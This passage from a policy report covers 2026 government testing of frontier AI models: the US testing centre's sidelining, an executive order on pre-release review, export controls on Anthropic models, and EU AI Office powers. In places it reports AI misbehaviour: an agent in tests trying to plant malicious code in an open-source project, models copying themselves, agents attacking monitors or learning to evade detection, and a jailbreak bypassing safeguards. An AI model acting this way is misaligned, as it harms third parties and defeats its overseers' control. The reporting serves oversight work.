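Two other cases from 2026 fall short. OpenAI did not credit AISI with the tighter restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a legal order, not advice.

The lack of a public example of government testing delaying a release is only moderate evidence that it has never happened. If a company had not announced a release date, it could hold a model back for a week to fix a flaw without outsiders noticing. Government testers keep many of their results confidential, and a company has little to gain from announcing that they found a serious problem. For instance, OpenAI had to patch the seven attacks AISI found before it released ChatGPT agent, and it has not said whether this affected the release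 date.

Testers may also get access too late to influence the most important decisions. After testing GPT-5, METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger of the model acting against its developers or copying itself, the best time to respond would already have passed. By then OpenAI could have been using the model internally, and someone could have stolen the weights. METR therefore wanted such assessments to happen before or during training, or to leave a margin for further gains in ability. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI missed even the period before Mythos 5.1's launch when Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

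## The US testing centre and its dependence on the executive

In 2025, testers at a small centre in the US Commerce Department found a way to take over ChatGPT agent sessions. Like AISI, the centre depends on companies' consent, but in 2026 the US government became the bigger source of uncertainty. The White House removed one director within days and ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on AI models. By the autumn, senior staff were reportedly answering to presidential advisers.

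### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute started with a budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, including major AI companies, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki with machine-written summaries. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

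In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department also changed the centre's priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in the government, according to a report at the time by SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's six current functions, none of which includes the word "safety". The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

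The centre's role in defending American companies against foreign rules creates a conflict of interest with its testing role, because it gives the centre a reason not to announce that one of those companies' models is dangerous. The conflict alone is not evidence that the centre has softened a result.

The centre's day-to-day work changed less than its name. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, ranging from security research to comparisons of American and foreign AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. It also still has a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

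### The agreements of May 2026

By the time the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes the main terms:

- The centre can evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterwards, and do other research with the companies.
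- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the centre convenes.
- The two sides share information, and any changes a company makes to its product as a result are voluntary.

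NIST says the drafting leaves room to respond quickly as AI advances. This flexibility is useful, but the announcement specifies neither a minimum testing period nor what happens if a company declines to submit a model. The word "frequently" also leaves unclear how often testers get only the version with its safeguards on.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. If it did all of them after the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, a fast pace for such a small staff. NIST does not separate tests done before release from those done after, or brief checks from long investigations, so the total shows that companies cooperated but gives little indication of how thorough the tests were.

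By 11 May the Commerce Department's page about the agreements had disappeared, and its link later redirected to the centre's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed Trump's executive order on AI testing (republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The announcement of the agreements is on NIST's website, so the removal was either partial or temporary. These reports don't suggest that the agreements lapsed.

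### What the executive controls

The White House could do this because the centre is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out the centre's duties, so the administration can change them without Congress.

The centre's latest change of name is a small example of its dependence on the executive. In autumn 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If a statute had fixed the centre's name, the president could not have changed it by executive order.

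The centre has no power to compel a company, and nobody in the federal government has to listen to it, according to Transformer. It has to persuade a company to fix a problem or another part of the government to use its own powers.

Publication had seemed to be the centre's one independent means of pressure, but it also turned out to depend on the White House. A bill to establish the centre in law would make it harder to abolish or sideline, but the centre would still be part of the executive branch.

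### A budget of $10 million

The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the models became far more capable, and the centre took on the Action Plan's seventeen tasks and at least three more companies.

Comparisons of the centre's funding with that of Britain's AISI differ mostly because they count different money for the centre. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding, but it counts about $15 million for the centre this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also says AISI has more than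 three times as many staff. AISI has about 100, so the American centre probably has around 30.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn much more in the private sector. He wants to attract skilled people for limited "tours of duty".

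The centre is short of money partly because the House Appropriations Committee has capped what the bill can authorise for it at $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for the centre to have more money and responsibility. That is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests, but OpenAI may prefer a tester it knows, which has no power over it, to a new one with more power.

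### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. He left four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration, and some officials told the Wall Street Journal they thought the dispute was the reason for his removal.

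There is a reasonable argument for keeping a company's former employee away from decisions about its models. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and the centre kept Christiano, who came from OpenAI. If the White House objected to Burns only because of Anthropic, it was applying a political test rather than a general rule about conflicts of interest.

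His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. The administration did not say why he left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, but the centre still had no permanent head in November.

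### The end of public reports

According to the same Wall Street Journal story, which cited unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre in early June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409.

The officials said the reason was the order's implementation. Some of their colleagues saw a struggle for control, believing that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. They also believed that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same week discussed threats from AI and named security officials, but not the centre.

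Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into networks could help an attacker choose a tool. But a complete halt to publication, unlike AISI's selective approach, also hides results that carry no such risk, including those that might embarrass a company or the government.

The halt was not complete. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that this assessment and one of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were public by late July. The instruction may not have covered Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception.

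Either way, the public lost the reports that were hardest to replace. Any competent laboratory can repeat the centre's tests of the two Chinese models, because their weights are public, but very few outsiders can test an unreleased American model with its safeguards off.

In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, which does not name the members or report an answer. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to explain, in an unclassified reply within 30 days, how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They complained of a "black-box" process that might push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

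According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration has also declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, key documents about its voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### Testing without much say in decisions

The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model a few days before the June export order took it offline, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The officials in the first discussions came from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's leadership. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday, after the decision. The centre was also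 peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer also reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the centre found. The centre's record was better in 2025, when OpenAI credited it with finding two serious flaws in ChatGPT agent. This comparison is only suggestive. The centre may have looked for other things, or the companies may have left out its findings because they were classified.

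In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government. The White House did not name the centre as a participant, but it did name the Commerce Department, through which the centre could still contribute. Overall, the evidence supports Transformer's view that the administration had sidelined the centre without closing it, since the centre kept its access to the models but people elsewhere decided what to do about them.

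### The incident guidance of October 2026

The centre continued to publish guidance, including the ten voluntary incident practices it released on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre drew on its experience of running secure tests to write the document, and that members of a NIST consortium gave feedback.

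The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system and may not harm any computer. The National Law Review gives unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as examples. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

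In AISI's July 2026 tests, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This would count as a control incident under the definition, because neither AISI nor an attacker had told the agent to do it. It would not count if the agent had been following a hidden command that a hacker had planted on a website, because the guidance treats such actions as instructed.

Operators should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. The practices include:

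- giving each agent only the access its task requires, and blocking every network connection that is not on an approved list;
- placing "canaries", or tripwires, where an agent should never go;
- testing the monitoring systems themselves, since an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor;
- shutting down an agent that misbehaves and pausing similar ones;
- replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it.

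The guidance also asks developers to recover from incidents during training in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. If a developer simply penalises the behaviour it detected, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to stay within its limits.

Organisations should also report control incidents and near-misses to the centre and the NSA, though any reporting beyond what the law already requires would be voluntary. The centre could become the place where the government learns about these incidents, if companies choose to report them.

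In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the guidance is written for the wrong people (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). He counts about 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. His criticism is partly fair, because the guidance tells operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised but gives those victims little advice on detecting or stopping an agent themselves. Mitiga sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in making this criticism.

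NIST also plans to update its main guide on handling cyber incidents to cover AI, and to set up a group in which organisations can share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plans follow a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. This work helps anyone who runs AI agents, but it does not replace the missing reports, which described how particular models performed.

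### The move towards the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Cairncross, who had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

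A senior Commerce Department official added that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him. If so, the White House's role dates from about April, the month it removed Burns, and the October plan extended an existing arrangement.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports probably describe the same change, though they differ on how many people it affects. Neither says that the centre has formally left the Commerce Department, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

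Critics fear that political staff could now alter or bury a finding to please the AI industry. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objects to the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He worries that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and says the government should openly explain decisions of such public importance.

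Others think the centre could gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Events in June give this view some support. The centre had tested a model that the government was about to restrict, but its leaders were not among the officials who first discussed what to do. People who work beside those officials are more likely to be heard. Kratsios, one of the centre's new managers, had already told Congress that it needed more resources.

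The centre could gain access to decision-makers and at the same time lose freedom to contradict them. It had little legal independence to begin with. The White House removed Burns and stopped the reports while the centre's staff still formally answered to the Commerce Department. The department did provide some distance, because White House officials had to go through it to reach the testers. An informal arrangement reduces that distance and leaves no public record of who told the centre what to do.

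So far, the evidence for the critics is stronger. Public reports did stop, at least until November, and the hoped-for money had not arrived. Congress controls the budget, so White House goodwill alone cannot provide that money. The strongest evidence against the critics would be a new public report that was unflattering to the maker of an American model.

The centre also faces competition from private auditors. In early December the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met AI companies to discuss the accord the companies had signed in September. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to start reviewing compliance by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

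Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role that leaves for government testers. One possible role is work that requires classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But under its list of functions, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so even this work may go to the security agencies.

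## The 2026 US review order and the export controls on Anthropic

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies the lead in reviewing frontier models under a scheme described as voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from all customers. Critics concluded that, in practice, American companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

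### What the order says

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set the classified cyber threshold for covered frontier models, build a process for measuring models against it, and design a voluntary framework with developers. NIST, which houses the government's existing testing centre, has only a consulting role.

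The NSA's director decides on covered status after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" comes just after a discussion of the threshold and could refer to the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an article for the national security law site Lawfare, reads it as covering individual models. She also points out that the director does not have to wait for a developer to ask.

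Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. This early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

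Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply, although the full thirty would be enough for the European code's 20 business days. The order also does not limit how long trusted partners can have the model before the public gets it, or require a developer to act on what the government finds. The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

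Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This prevents agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but not from using powers that Congress gave them in other laws. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue on the basis of 3(c) alone.

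### How 90 days became 30

A draft from May 2026 would have given the government access to models up to 90 days before release. Some companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, while a group of Republican politicians wanted potentially dangerous systems to need government approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

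The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Tillipman writes that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation. Trump explained, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed the revised order twelve days later.

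BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable changes between the two versions, both in the part on access. The window fell to 30 days, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the shorter window and the language on licensing as signs that the administration wanted to see advanced models without formally approving them. Even the shorter window, if used in full, would give testers ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

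### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the letter that required a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model.

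According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and says all of them could do it.

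If that is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce this danger. But the test is the company's own, and outsiders have little to compare it with. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had so far provided only verbal evidence.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a broader fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The two explanations are compatible, since a way around the safeguards matters more when a foreign intelligence service can open an account.

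#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries.

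Both grounds are open to challenge:

- An export rule from January 2025 had covered model weights. The June letter covered the models themselves, and Mayer Brown says this may be the first time the department has treated a model as controlled technology.
- The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
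- The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A court may never rule on whether it had, because the controls ended so soon.

The department also acted without the wide consultation that Trump's order required for the voluntary scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress had already raised concerns about the effect on American competitiveness and on other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

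#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in daily talks and said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

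By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says the government's testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre thought this of the old safeguards too, its findings give little support to the decision to restrict Fable 5, but Anthropic is the only source for those findings.

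Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for government research, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. This is good evidence that an export order can lead to wider access for testers even though it contains no right to test. The order's contribution is harder to judge, because Anthropic had been working with the government for nearly two years and says that some of the commitments reflect that work.

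The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

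### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group. It said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

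About 20 organisations with White House approval got the model. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

| Model | Restriction | Legal force | When it eased |
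|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic disabled it for everyone | Binding order | 30 June |
| Mythos 5 | The same | Binding order | 26 June for listed partners; 30 June for the rest |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved organisations | Request | 8 July |

Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the main uncertainty since 12 June had been whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The suspicion was reasonable because the company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. The treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that the dispute fully explains the government's actions, although only Anthropic received a legal order.

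### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In August, an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Days earlier, the White House had reportedly dropped its request that companies keep new models from British testers.

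The most detailed description of the framework comes from three unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, as relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They said it applies to closed models and exempts open-source ones. The models would sit in secure environments during the review, and the company's employees would have only limited use of them for up to 30 days. The limit on employee use needs confirmation, because it is not in the executive order and would seriously burden companies that rely on their newest models for their own research.

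The order defines a covered model by its capability and also lacks the exemption. The exemption leaves out the models for which a warning before release would be most useful, because their makers cannot withdraw them afterwards.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, but that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the process can plan its testing and release date around it, while a smaller rival may not know whether its model is covered. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

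There is no public list of the models that companies have submitted under the framework or that the NSA has designated as covered. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the government before the framework was finished. According to reports in September, American testers saw new models first, which suggests that later OpenAI and Anthropic models went through some review. The reports do not show which of these models passed the cyber threshold or whether any developer declined to take part.

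Tillipman accepts that the test questions and scoring rules should stay confidential, because developers could otherwise prepare their models for the test. But she objects to hiding the standard itself, how officials apply it, and any means of challenging the result.

### Is this licensing in fact?

The order does not create a licensing system, in which a company needs official approval before it releases a product and faces a penalty for releasing it without approval. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. The dispute is about whether the government's conduct has had the same effect as licensing.

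The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it has, based on several developments taken together. It says the administration now sets secret standards, influences who gets a model early, and decides when the public can have it, and that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the October article in Lawfare, so the two should not count as independent support.

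Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, offers independent support from the right. In his essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he calls the order an involuntary licensing regime. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. In the newsletter version, published in Hyperdimensional, he says he will be working for OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the matter.

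Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every request for a public release until it had a safety standard. Fable 5 was available again within a week of his essay and GPT-5.6 had approval within two weeks, before the framework was finished. His complaint that the requirements were unknown was more accurate, because both companies got approval without any published standard that the next developer could follow.

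Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* claims that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The export controls clearly had that effect, but the claim about what officials knew is harder to verify, since they may not have realised that Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

#### Pressure through government contracts

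Tillipman thinks the compulsion will come mostly from the government's role as a customer. An agency could require bidders for a contract to participate in the review, or give a higher score to those who do. Participation would be optional under the second method, but few suppliers would want to start at a disadvantage. Contractors could then demand the same from the companies whose models they build on, so a developer could face this pressure even if it sells nothing to the government.

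Two precedents make Tillipman's forecast plausible. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office, became in practice a requirement for selling to agencies, and later became law. The Energy Department has already turned another Trump order, on "woke AI", into a contract clause that binds subcontractors at every level. But Tillipman names no contract that requires a developer to take part in the frontier-model review.

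She also notes that a court temporarily blocked both the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic and a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology. Companies can therefore resist this kind of pressure, but Anthropic's rivals had already seen how a dispute with the government could harm a company before the court acted.

#### The case that it is still voluntary

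The White House presents the scheme as collaboration, and its main evidence is section 3(c). Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). She said the approach would put critical infrastructure first and help fix vulnerabilities before attackers used them. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

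The companies' support is weaker evidence than it seems. As Tillipman points out, they expected to help write the framework, they wanted federal business, and joining a voluntary scheme helps them argue against a compulsory one. Espinel and the companies also responded to the order before the government imposed the export controls, which showed what else it could do.

The defenders' better argument is that the restrictions were short. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos similarly.

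"Licensing in fact" is a fair description of late June and early July 2026, when two leading companies waited for officials to approve the wide release of their models. It is less certain that the phrase describes the months since. The clearest test would be a company releasing a covered model against the government's wishes. The scheme would look voluntary if Commerce did nothing, while a second export letter would show that companies need approval in practice. No such case is public, perhaps because no company wants to risk finding out how Commerce would respond.

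For now, developers face some of the delay of a licensing system without the protections of a good licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The lack of published criteria also leaves room for favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines one political party getting a model before an election while the other does not. Neither offers evidence that such favouritism has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the criteria are secret.

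### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Badly designed tasks could cause the benchmark to miss a dangerous model, and the same officials would have to notice the flaw themselves. Other agencies help build the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials, but they all work for the same administration.

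The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

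This would add time to a review that lasts 30 days at most, though the federation thinks the delay is manageable. A more serious weakness is that these centres depend on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The centres would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer, but less able to resist pressure from the government.

Tillipman would move more of the work away from the NSA. The Commerce Department's testing centre would publish a common method, and accredited outside assessors would use it to run tests, while the NSA contributed secret threat information in a confidential annex. This would let developers and courts see what the designation means, but the testing centre would need more funding and firmer legal standing. Ball prefers government-licensed private auditors, who could pay more than the civil service and examine a whole company rather than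 one model. He concedes that at first they would mostly check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

### Other federal measures

The Biden administration's reporting rule under the Defense Production Act followed from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. Trump's 2026 order covers the models themselves, not just reports about them, but imposes no duty.

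The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry could obtain internal records that testers who rely on companies' voluntary cooperation never see, but it would not in itself give government scientists a model to test.

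The White House accord of September, which the Super Intelligence Force has begun discussing with the companies, is again voluntary. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. These auditors could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the June order lacks, but the companies will choose them. A company that missed the deadline would break its promise to the president but not the law, though Anthropic's experience in June suggests it might still face consequences.

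## The European AI Office and its legal power to evaluate models

The European Union has put into law much of what British and American testers have to ask for. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand a company's documents, test its models, order a model off the European market and fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far the Office seems to have used only its power to demand documents.

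The Act places some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test the models adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The systemic risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Publishing the weights does not exempt a company from these extra duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The American review framework, by contrast, reportedly excludes open models.

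### From a document request to a fine

If the Office suspected that a company had never properly tested whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks, it would probably start by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to request the documents the company has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. Before making the request, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

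If the documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without showing that the documents were insufficient. This second ground is important because a company can have its paperwork in order and still have a dangerous model.

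The next step is to demand changes. The power in *Article 93* is worded as a "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can require a company to meet its basic duties at any time. It can demand protections against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The text doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model, only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect good evidence. The company can instead offer its own fixes during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

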